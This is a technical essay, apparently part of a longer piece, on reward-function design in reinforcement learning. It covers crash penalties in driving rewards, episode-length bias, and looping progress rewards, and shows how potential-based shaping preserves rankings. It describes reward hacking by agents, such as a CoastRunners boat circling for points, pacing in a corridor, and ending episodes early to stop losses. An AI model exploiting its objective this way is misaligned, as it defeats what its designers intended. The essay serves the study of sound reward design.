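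The human benchmark has its own weaknesses. Police reports omit many minor bumps, whereas a simulator can count every contact. People also differ in the risks they accept. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares possible car trajectories under several measures of risk, including the average outcome and the worst case. The ranking changes with the measure and the level of risk allowed, and the paper concludes that no trajectory is best for everyone. It also cites preference data in which people disagree about the best way to drive. This disagreement hardly matters for a reward function that is wrong by a factor of a thousand, because no plausible group of people would approve it, but it would matter for one close to human standards.

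One of the seven failures probably shouldn't count, because Jaritz and colleagues trained their cars for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards don't apply to it. That leaves six of eight reward functions that rank the crash above the parked car.

### The car that never moves

One practical argument for lenient penalties is that an agent crashes often while it is learning. If the penalty matches human standards, the agent may learn to stop moving, which is the right choice given how badly it drives. It then gathers no more experience and never improves.

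The three-drives example shows how early this can happen. Suppose a safe arrival is worth 10 and the agent currently arrives on half its trips. Driving then has a positive expected return only if the crash penalty is less than 10. Once the agent arrives on 99% of its trips, that limit rises to 990. With the penalty of 1,995 needed for one collision per 2,000 km, driving is worth attempting only for an agent that already arrives about 99.5% of the time.

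Agents do get stuck in this way. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its own driving system with several older reward designs and reports that designs made only of penalties led to cars that barely moved. Under another design, dominated by large safety penalties, the car drove comfortably but often too cautiously. The penalty-only cases are weak evidence for the objection, which concerns rewards under which good driving would beat parking if the agent could learn to drive well enough. With no reward for driving, a safe trip earns no more than staying parked, so standing still is the best policy however skilled the agent becomes.

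Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well. Alternatively, the designer can set the true reward function, with a risk tolerance suited to real roads, but start training with a smaller collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Because the reduction is temporary, it doesn't change the final ranking of policies.

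They also explain the problem with keeping the penalty low permanently. The right amount of leniency depends on how well the current policy drives, so it would have to change as the agent learned. But the reward function is supposed to define the task, and the acceptable crash rate does not depend on the learner's skill. A fixed standard seems right for judging a finished car, but as of 2023 the proposed training method had not been tested on driving rewards that pass the checks, and Knox and colleagues left a demonstration to future research.

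Some evidence suggests that a good starting policy helps. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, discuss earlier work by Lu and colleagues, whose reward function penalised only collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, standing still would have been optimal. The car learned to drive anyway, which Jaeger and colleagues attribute partly to additional training in imitating human drivers and partly to an artefact of the simulator. Other vehicles replayed recorded journeys without reacting, so they would run into a car that stood still.

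A car can also stay still for reasons unrelated to the collision penalty. Jaeger and colleagues trained agents with the reward function of an earlier system, Roach, which adds up terms for speed, position and orientation. When they raised the number of samples in each update from 256 to 1,024, the agent stopped driving on many routes. Its score on a CARLA benchmark, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for infractions, fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. A stationary car still earned good rewards for position and orientation, and lost only part of the speed reward.

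### Driving rewards since the survey

The reward functions in the survey are six to nine years old, and designers have since tried several other structures. Jaeger and colleagues propose a much simpler one to replace Roach's. It awards up to 100 points in proportion to how much of the route the car completes, with fewer points for any stretch where the car speeds or breaks another soft rule. A collision ends the episode and deducts one further point.

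A crash halfway therefore earns 50 − 1 = 49, against 0 for a parked car, so this reward function fails the same comparison as the seven in the survey. It also ranks a car that crashes after nine-tenths of its route above one that stops safely after eight-tenths. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the penalty low, writing that it has to be small enough not to punish the agent early in training for starting to drive. They do not raise it later, and rely on the points that a crashed car forfeits to ensure that a perfect drive always ranks first.

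The trained agent scored 64 on the benchmark, 42 points more than Roach. A reward function can evidently misrank crashes and still train a better driver than other reward functions do. Because the total is capped at 100, a final penalty above 100 would rank every crash below parking, and a designer could phase it in as Knox and colleagues suggest.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a reward function that varies from car to car. They trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, with a single policy controlling all the moving vehicles. Each car has up to eight waypoints, and reaching each one adds 0.25 to its reward. A collision subtracts C·(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The policy receives C as an input, so it learns to drive both carefully and carelessly.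 For testing, they set C to 1.

At that setting, the reward function ranks a crash halfway through a trip below staying parked. Ignoring some much smaller terms, a crash at 50 km/h subtracts 2.39 and the four waypoints reached before it add 1, so the return is −1.39. But a safe trip has a return of 2, which puts the indifference point at p = 1.39/3.39 = 0.41. Waypoints are about five seconds apart, so a trip of eight waypoints covers roughly 560 metres at this speed, and the indifference point corresponds to one collision every 0.66 km. This is stricter than Isele's reward function and more lenient than Cai's.

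During training, a collision does not end the trip for the half of the cars whose value of C is below 0.5. Such a car can crash at 50 km/h, drive on to all its waypoints and finish with a return of at least 0.8, well above the return for staying parked. Sisask and colleagues intended this because they wanted some reckless drivers in the traffic. Their method resembles the remedy that Knox and colleagues proposed, since the policy learns under mild penalties and then drives under a stricter one, but even the strictest penalty falls far short of a human standard.

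Other recent designs cancel the rewards that came before a crash. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) calculates the return over a stretch of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or leaves the road by more than half a metre, the return for the whole stretch becomes −5, so progress within a stretch can never offset a crash. The size of the penalty still determines how much risk is acceptable. For example, if a step of good progress were worth 1, a safe stretch would be worth 27.5 with the paper's discount factor of 0.99. Driving would then score higher than standing still even with five crashes for each safe stretch.

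*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) has a similar rule, under which a collision overwrites the "total reward" with −50. If the total covers the episode, every episode with a crash has a return of −50. If it covers only the current step, the car keeps the reward from earlier steps, and a long enough drive makes up for the crash. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) ranks its driving aims by priority. When an event such as a collision ends the drive, the final step's reward includes only the reward for that event, but the rewards from earlier steps are unchanged.

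*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses the older additive form, adding rewards for distance and speed at every step and subtracting a fixed penalty for a crash. This reward passes the comparison only if the penalty exceeds the most reward the car can collect in half a route.

At the other extreme, *RAD* (2025) uses only penalties, for collisions and for straying from an expert driver's path. It correctly ranks a crash below parking. But the reward function measures the car's position relative to the nearest point on the expert's path, so a car parked on that path and pointing the right way scores the same as one that drives perfectly. The indifference point is therefore 1, so no risk of a crash is acceptable, and the reward function by itself gives the car no reason to set off.

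A policy that can avoid collisions earns more by doing so, even if the penalty is small, so a lenient indifference point does not mean that the trained car will crash that often. The Tartu reward function follows the design of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system that, according to Sisask and colleagues, was reported to drive more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

That record comes from traffic in which the policy also drove the other cars. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies by self-play under two reward functions. One had terms only for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, and the other added terms for comfort and lane-keeping. Under both, the cars rarely caused collisions among vehicles that drove as they did, but they were less safe in traffic controlled by a different driving model. A car in unfamiliar traffic may have no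 policy that avoids every crash. The Tartu reward function would then rank continuing to drive above stopping as long as the collisions were more than 0.66 km apart.

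## Episode length as an unstated aim

A reward that arrives at every step, whatever the agent does, raises or lowers the return as the episode gets longer. The designer may not have intended this, and it can change which behaviour ranks highest. In the survey of driving rewards, a parked car loses 0.01 at every step under Isele's reward function, and the simulation stops after 100 steps, so the car's return is −1. A longer time limit would have lowered that return even with the same reward function.

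### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the reward at every step. Without discounting, the return of a trajectory with T steps becomes

G′(τ) = G(τ) + c·T

Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes all returns by the same amount if the trajectories have the same length, so their ranking stays the same. If the agent can influence when the episode ends, the lengths can differ and the constant can change the ranking. For example, a walking robot can end an episode by falling, and a language model can write too many or too few reasoning steps.

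The table shows three possible runs of a delivery robot. Only a delivery earns a reward, of 10, before the designer adds the constant.

| Run | Steps | Return with c = 0 | Return with c = 0.5 | Return with c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the parcel | 20 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Wanders until time runs out | 50 | 0 | 25 | −50 |
| Falls down the stairs | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | −5 |

The delivery ranks first only if c lies between −2/3 and 1/3. Wandering ranks first when c = 0.5, and falling down the stairs ranks first when c = −1.

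Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the zero point of a score for whole trajectories is arbitrary. Designers cannot choose the zero point of per-step rewards as freely, because an episode that has ended is equivalent to one that continues with a reward of 0 at every step. Ending early therefore loses reward if the remaining steps would have had positive rewards, but avoids further losses if they would have had negative rewards, even when the episode ends in failure.

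Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which behavior is best in a task that never ends. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward that gives 1 at every step and subtracts a penalty for driving at the wrong speed. The task has no time limit or terminal state, so at the paper's discount factor of 0.99 the constant adds 100 to every return. If someone later changed the simulator so that a collision ended the episode, the constant would discourage crashes, because a crashed car would lose up to 100 points. Without the constant, all the rewards would be zero or negative, and a car stuck below its desired speed could raise its return by crashing.

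### The cost of waiting at a junction

*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. With penalties of 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, waiting for more than 1,000 steps would reduce the total reward more than colliding immediately.

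The agent would have to wait 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds at 0.2 seconds per step, before crashing could give a higher return. But a trial lasts at most 20 seconds, or 60 seconds in tests where obstacles block the view, so the total penalty for waiting is at most 1 or 3, respectively. Crashing to avoid that penalty therefore never increases the return. Discounting would make crashing the worse choice even without a time limit, because at γ = 0.99 the penalty for waiting forever adds up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.

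The step cost still affects how much risk is worth taking. A successful crossing earns 1, which is 11 more than a collision. Crossing one second (five steps) sooner raises the total reward by 0.05, which offsets an extra collision risk of 0.05/11, or about 1 in 220.

This can reverse the ranking of two policies that Isele and colleagues tested. In one experiment, obstacles 30 metres long hid part of the road. A hand-written rule, which crept forward until it could see and then waited for a gap, never crashed but often ran out of time. A trained network that could also creep forward sometimes crashed, but its successful crossings averaged 11.7 seconds, compared with 28.6 for the rule. The undiscounted returns below are calculated from these published figures and assume that the network's crashes took as long as its successful crossings.

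| Policy | Crossed | Crashed | Ran out of time | Expected return without the step cost | Expected return with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 84.1% | 0% | 15.9% | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| Trained network | 92.8% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 0.22 | −0.37 |

The rule that never crashes ranks first without the step cost, but adding the cost puts the network that crashes on one crossing in 14 first, because its trials are 109 steps shorter on average. The order changes at a step cost of about 0.006. A rough calculation with γ = 0.99 gives the same order in both columns. The simulated traffic did not slow down for the car, so real crash rates might be lower. But at the rates in the table, few passengers would choose the network to save an average of 22 seconds.

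### When length is the right thing to measure

The reward of −1 per step in Knox's grid example also penalises longer episodes, but it is sound because the designer cares about time and the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal.

If the episode can end without the agent reaching the goal, a reward of −1 per step needs another term. Suppose the goal is ten steps away and a pit that ends the episode is two steps away. The return is −2 for falling into the pit and −10 for reaching the goal. The pit needs a penalty of more than 8 to rank below the goal from this starting point, and a larger one from starting points where the goal is farther away.

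Even when the aim is to finish quickly and each step is penalized, discounting can favor a route that is slower on average if its length is uncertain. For example, suppose one route always takes 100 steps and another takes either 10 or 200 with equal probability, for an average of 105. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the uncertain route ranks higher because its expected return is −48.1, compared with −63.4 for the certain route.

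### Learned rewards whose sign is an accident

Some of the clearest evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In one widely used method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. Two common formulas for the agent's reward are −log(1 − D) and log D. Both rise with D, so they rank single actions identically. But the first is never negative, so when summed over an episode it favours long episodes, while the second is never positive and favours short ones.

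*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with positive rewards. An expert finishes a task in two moves, with rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48. An agent could instead make the first move, go back for a reward near 0, and then make both of the expert's moves. At γ = 0.99, the detour has a return of 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the expert's route.

In another experiment, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, was trained with D fixed at 0.5 for every action. The robot received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from the expert, so its return depended only on how long it stayed up. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a policy trained to copy the demonstrations directly. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned from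 its demonstrations. When the task was to move a simulated robot arm to a block as quickly as possible, the same positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a pair of tests for this bias. The agent can alternate between two states until the tenth step or leave early for a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so staying is best, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so leaving is best. They ran three implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the opposite. All three implemented the same published method, so a researcher who used only one of the tests could have mistaken a reward sign that happened to suit that test for a better implementation.

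Freire and colleagues also tested a program that learns rewards from comparisons between clips of behaviour. The clips were of equal length, so adding a constant to every reward raises both totals by the same amount, and the comparisons cannot be used to determine the right constant. In the EarlyTerm tasks, the program kept its random initial rewards, and some runs matched the expert while others did no better than chance.

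In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) fix the constant by convention. They estimate each trajectory's return from human comparisons, then shift the estimates so that either the lowest or the highest is 0. All the returns then have the same sign, which they say helps both policy learning and interpretation. If episodes vary in length, the choice between lowest and highest would also determine whether a longer episode gains or loses reward.

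Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, compared positive and negative rewards in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. Episodes in the other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, and the agent succeeds only if it has already opened the red one. In DistShift, touching lava also ends the episode. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent succeeded.

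| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, learned | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative, learned | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Either sign, learned | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Learned value for the terminal state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |

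With learned positive rewards, episodes ran to the time limit in all five tasks. A constant negative reward was enough for the agent to solve Empty without any information from the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. In GoToDoor, the same reward led the agent to open the nearest door, whatever its colour. Learned negative rewards also produced shorter episodes in GoToDoor than learned rewards that could take either sign, but slightly fewer successes.

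Each percentage comes from 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. Positive rewards failed too badly and too consistently for chance to explain it. The advantage of rewards that can take either sign over negative ones is less certain, since the gap in GoToDoor is about two episodes.

### Giving each ending a value

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by learning a reward for the terminal state instead of leaving it at 0. They treat the agent as staying in that state forever. If its reward there is v per step, the ending is worth

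γ·v/(1 − γ)

which is 49.5 for v = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. In their two-move example, any v above about 0.15 puts the expert's route ahead of the detour. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

The last row of the previous table shows a weakness of the method. The method represents every terminal state identically, so the goal and a failure receive the same value. That may explain the 26% success rate in GoToDoor, where opening the wrong door looks the same as opening the right one. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so some of the shortfall could come from that change.

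A designer who writes rewards by hand can avoid this problem by giving each ending its own value, as Isele and colleagues did for collisions and successful crossings. If each step subtracts k from the total reward and an episode has at most N steps, a failure penalty above k·N ensures that failing immediately never earns a higher total than waiting. In Isele's longer trials, k·N is 3 and the penalty is 10. The network still had a 7.1% crash rate, so following this rule does not ensure that the accepted level of risk is reasonable.

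Making all episodes the same length cancels the effect of adding a constant to every step's reward, but only if the constant is also added to the steps after the agent reaches the goal or fails. Filling those steps with zeros gives the same returns as ending the episode. The designer still has to decide how much to reward each step spent at the destination or in a wreck, and the simulator has to keep running after the goal or failure.

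### Time limits

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2017) distinguishes time limits that are part of the task from limits that only restart training. When the limit is part of the task, the paper includes the remaining time in the agent's input. In one example, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 and then get a reward of -1 at every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, but an agent cannot learn this without some way to tell the time.

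A real deadline can also encourage risk. Pardo and colleagues simulate a car in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. A collision and a missed deadline both have a return of 0, so overtaking can't lower the return of a car that would otherwise run out of time.

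When the time limit only restarts training, the algorithm should not treat it as the end of the task. Many algorithms estimate the future return from each state. Pardo and colleagues use that estimate at the cut-off, where standard implementations use 0. With this correction, Hopper trained on episodes of 200 steps and learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

The same correction would remove one of the safeguards in Isele's reward function. Real junctions do not reset after 60 seconds, so the total penalty for waiting would keep growing. It still could not exceed 1 at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.999 its maximum is 10, which equals the collision penalty. At γ = 0.9995, waiting more than 4.6 minutes would be penalized more than crashing immediately. A designer who corrects the time limit or raises the discount factor therefore needs to check the collision penalty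 again.

### Ending episodes on purpose

Early termination can also be a deliberate part of the reward design. Researchers who train simulated characters to copy recorded human movements often end the episode when the character falls. If every step earns between 0 and 1, a character that falls at step 100 of a 500-step episode forfeits up to 400 points, so the researchers don't need to add a separate penalty for falling. Ending the episode also keeps the training data from filling up with steps in which the character struggles on the ground.

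This method depends on the sign of the rewards. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, perfect imitation scores 0 per step and anything worse scores below 0. The rewards still rank individual movements in the same order, but falling immediately ends the episode and stops the losses, so it can have a higher total than 500 steps of imperfect imitation.

Too much reward for survival can lead an agent to neglect its task. Hopper's usual reward function includes a bonus for each step the agent stays up, as well as a reward for moving forward. Pardo and colleagues found that, without discounting or information about the remaining time, the agent could learn to stay in place and collect the bonus.

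### Rewards centred on zero

Jena and colleagues recommend the formula log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when the classifier rates an action as more likely than not to be the expert's and negative when it rates it as less likely. In their argument, every expert action earns R and every other action loses R. An agent that goes back one step and then repeats the expert's action therefore gains nothing from the loop, whereas finishing the task earns one more R.

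Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with the same formula commonly learn to end the episode early, because the classifier can easily tell the agent from the expert early in training and most rewards are therefore negative. The formula allows both positive and negative rewards but does not ensure that they balance. This may have been less of a problem for Jena and colleagues because their grid tasks were short, with the expert needing only about ten steps.

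The argument also assumes that a wrong action sets the agent back by only one step. If one wrong action undid five steps of progress, the agent would lose R once and then earn it five times on the way back, for a net gain of 4R per loop without discounting.

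## Progress rewards that can be collected repeatedly

An agent can gain reward by going in circles whenever it earns more for moving forward than it loses for moving back. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, met this problem when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant target. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024), the target was 1,000 metres away, and the agent used one neural network to balance and another to steer.

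In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the target but did not penalise it for driving away. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and that the reward function rewarded this behaviour (quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

Suppose the bicycle earns a reward of 1 for each metre it gets closer to the target. On a circle with a 20-metre radius, it gets about 40 metres closer during half of each lap and moves the same distance away, without penalty, during the other half. Each lap therefore earns about 40, and 25 laps earn about 1,000, as much as riding all the way to the target. With a 50-metre radius, ten laps are enough. In either case, the bicycle covers about 3.1 km and ends up where it started.

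Parr (2024), in the lecture notes *Shaping*, attributes the circling to a different reward, a bonus for balancing that adds up to more than the reward for arriving. This explanation doesn't match Randløv and Alstrøm's account, but such a bonus would also favour circling if turning towards the target risked a fall. Parr's other example is a robot footballer with a reward for getting the ball. The robot can earn more by vibrating against the ball, touching it repeatedly, than by trying to score.

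OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

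### A loop in a corridor

A corridor with a few cells is enough to reproduce the fault. The agent starts three cells from a goal. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode, each move towards it earns 1, and each move away earns 0. Going straight there returns

1 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 13

Pacing back and forth for 200 steps returns 100, because half of the moves are towards the goal. Pacing matches the return of the direct route after 26 steps. If the goal were worth 1,000 instead of 10, this would take 2,006 steps, so a larger reward for arriving only delays the problem.

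An agent that observes the current time step can earn an even higher return. With a limit of 200 steps, it can pace until just before the end and reach the goal on step 199, for a return of 111. A designer who counted only successful arrivals would give this agent a perfect score, even though it took 199 steps to reach a goal three steps away.

The discount factor γ can determine whether the loop is worth more than reaching the goal. At γ = 0.9, pacing forever is worth 5.3 and going straight to the goal is worth 10.8, so the direct route ranks first. At γ = 0.99, pacing is worth 50.3 and the direct route is worth 12.8, so pacing ranks first. A designer might therefore see sensible behaviour in early tests and discover the loop only after raising the discount factor.

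In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) tested a larger version of the corridor as a simplified bicycle problem. Their agent had to cross a 20 by 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right within 10,000 steps. It received a reward for arriving and a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, its performance got worse with training because it learned to follow the loop instead of heading for the goal.

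### Rewarding the change in a potential

The obvious repair is to subtract as much for a retreat as the agent earns for an approach. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be thought of as the height of the ground at that point. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward, here called the base reward, plus a shaping reward:

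F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a trajectory passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the next one subtracts it. The same happens to the potential of every other state between the start and the end, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The route between the first and last states affects this total only through its length, because a longer route discounts the final potential more heavily. If the final potential is 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping then changes the return of every trajectory from that start by the same amount.

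In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so it rises from −3 at the start to 0 at the goal. Without discounting, each step toward the goal earns 1 and each step away loses 1. The table compares the resulting returns with those from the base reward alone and from the original progress reward.

| Behaviour | Base reward only | With 1 per approach | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
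| Goes straight to the goal | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Paces for 200 steps | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Paces, then arrives on step 199 | 10 | 111 | 13 |

Pacing for 200 steps no longer increases the total reward. Arriving late still gets the same total as taking the direct route because the base reward has no penalty for time. A designer who wants the agent to hurry has to add a per-step penalty to the base reward or use a discount factor.

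Many dense rewards score the agent's current state rather than its improvement since the last step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares these two forms for robot locomotion. At every step, the direct form rewards the robot with Φ, a score of its state, while the potential-based form rewards it with the change in Φ. An agent that received a direct reward of 1 for being in the cell next to the goal could wait there and collect it forever. Rewarding the change instead works for any running score of progress, including scores for successive reasoning steps in a language model.

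Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing more about the environment, a shaping reward of any other form may make the best policy for the combined reward a poor one for the base reward. Such a reward need not do harm in every task. When Harutyunyan and colleagues tried an uncorrected bonus on balancing a pole on a moving cart, it performed less poorly than on the grid.

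### Conditions for leaving the ranking unchanged

The discount factor in F has to match the one in the return, or the terms do not cancel. Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave it out of F. Suppose Φ is 0 at the goal and 20 minus the distance everywhere else, and that returns use γ = 0.99. With the correct formula, going straight to the goal has a return of −7.2 and pacing forever has a return of −17.0. If the designer uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, the returns are −6.8 for going straight and 0.5 for pacing, so pacing ranks first. The mismatch leaves a small reward, proportional to Φ, for every step spent in a state with a positive potential.

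The discount factor to match is the one the learning algorithm uses. Matching it preserves the algorithm's existing ranking, including any error from discounting a task that people would not discount.

The potential also has to be 0 wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent chooses between them from a state with a potential of 0, and γ = 0.99, its shaped return is 990 for the first and 109.9 for the second. The shaped return is higher for the wrong state at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1.

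Setting both final potentials to 0 restores the returns of 0 and 100. It also cancels any shaping reward the agent accumulated, since the last step subtracts the potential the agent had reached. Grześ points out that giving a shaping reward of 0 on the last step would not be enough, because the same difference in potential could exist one step earlier.

A time limit also creates terminal states. Grześ sets the potential to 0 in the state where a run stops, but that state keeps its usual potential when a run only passes through it. In the corridor, this correction raises the return for 200 steps of pacing from 0 to 3. The direct route still returns 13, so the gap is 10, the same as under the base reward. Without the correction, the gap is 13. The direct route ranks above pacing either way, but the larger gap could distort a comparison between gambles.

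When a time limit only restarts training, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding an estimate of the future return at the cut-off. If the algorithm does this, the state at the cut-off should keep its usual potential, Φ. The estimate comes from shaped rewards, so an accurate one is already lower by Φ, and the potential in the last shaping reward cancels this reduction. Setting the potential to 0 would bring back the error.

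Muslimani and colleagues proved that, with an infinite horizon, potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all gambles over trajectories if and only if the gambles have the same distribution of starting states. In the corridor, a direct run from three cells away has a shaped return of 13, while one from the cell next to the goal has a shaped return of 11, although both have a base return of 10. This does not affect comparisons between policies that face the same mixture of starting states, but someone who tests a shaped reward function on recorded runs with different starting points could mistake the difference for a fault. Adding Φ(s₀) back to each shaped return, or scoring the runs with the base reward alone, avoids the problem.

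### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding each state's potential to its initial Q-values.

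The corridor shows why. Suppose one learner starts with Q-values of 0 and receives the shaping reward, while another starts with Q-values equal to Φ and receives only the base reward. Both move from three cells away to two, and rewards are not discounted. The shaped learner receives 1 and its estimate for the next state is 0, so its old estimate of 0 was too low by 1. The unshaped learner receives 0 and its estimate for the next state is −2, so its old estimate of −3 was also too low by 1.

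The algorithm corrects each Q-value by a fraction of the error, so both learners make the same correction. Wiewiora proved by induction that their corrections stay the same as long as they have the same experiences, so their Q-values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, so the two learners also behave alike.

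The potential is therefore a first guess that experience gradually corrects, and a good guess saves time. If Φ(s) equals the best return available from s, the shaped task has an optimal value of 0 everywhere, and the algorithm has almost nothing left to learn. Ng and colleagues tried to approximate this on a grid where a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random one otherwise. With a reward of −1 per step, they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) report in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that potentials of this kind greatly improved training efficiency.

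Wiewiora warns that if the starting values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. If they are too high, the time grows only polynomially, at least in deterministic environments, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than its starting value, so the agent moves on to others. The best policy is the same in both cases, but training may end before the agent learns it.

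For small tables, Wiewiora advises setting the starting values directly instead of using a shaping reward. This is harder with a neural network, which has no separate entry for each state.

Shaping may also become less necessary as algorithms improve. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* reports that Le, Chung and colleagues trained a single agent to balance the bicycle and reach the target without shaping, about twenty years after the original experiments.

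### Potentials that a program finds

Choosing a potential requires some idea of which states are promising, and distance is a poor guide in a maze. Adamczyk and colleagues therefore base the potential on the agent's current Q-values. They multiply a state's highest Q-value by a constant η, so the potential changes as the agent learns. They proved that the Q-values converge if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Once they converge, the method subtracts the same amount from every action's value in a state, so the best action stays the same.

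They tested the method on 40 Atari video games, with 10 million training steps per game, and report faster learning than without shaping. The best setting overall was close to η = 2. The proof doesn't cover this setting, because its limit on η, (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), can never exceed 1 and is only about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. To compare individual games, they tried six non-zero values of η with five runs each and kept the best-scoring value. This favours the new method over the baseline, which had only one setting, so the gains in single games are probably smaller than they look.

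Curiosity bonuses can also lead an agent to neglect its task. They encourage exploration by rewarding the agent for experiences such as reaching unfamiliar states. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such bonuses into a potential-based form. In tests on DoorKey, the grid world with a locked door, and on Cliff Walking, the conversion kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and in some cases made training faster.

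Harutyunyan and colleagues try to convert any reward into potential-based shaping, including the bonus for moves right or down that had trapped their grid agent in a loop. Their program learns a potential for each state-action pair and adjusts it until the shaping reward matches the bonus on average. On the grid, this agent avoided the loop and learned significantly faster than one rewarded only for reaching the goal.

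The method's guarantee is doubtful, however. Once the potential has settled, the shaping reward equals the original bonus on average, so a looping agent has the same incentive to continue as before. The terms still cancel except for −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action, a₀, and so is no longer constant. The paper's proof eliminates this term by starting the potential at 0, but the potential moves away from 0 during learning. The good results over 100 episodes may show only that the agent found the goal before this mattered.

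### What shaping cannot repair

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking given by the base reward, including any mistake in it. Klassen notes that for every policy, the shaped value of a state is the original value minus Φ. In the three-drives example, no choice of Φ can make the gamble with a 10% chance of a crash rank below staying parked. To correct the ranking, the designer has to change the rewards for arriving and crashing.

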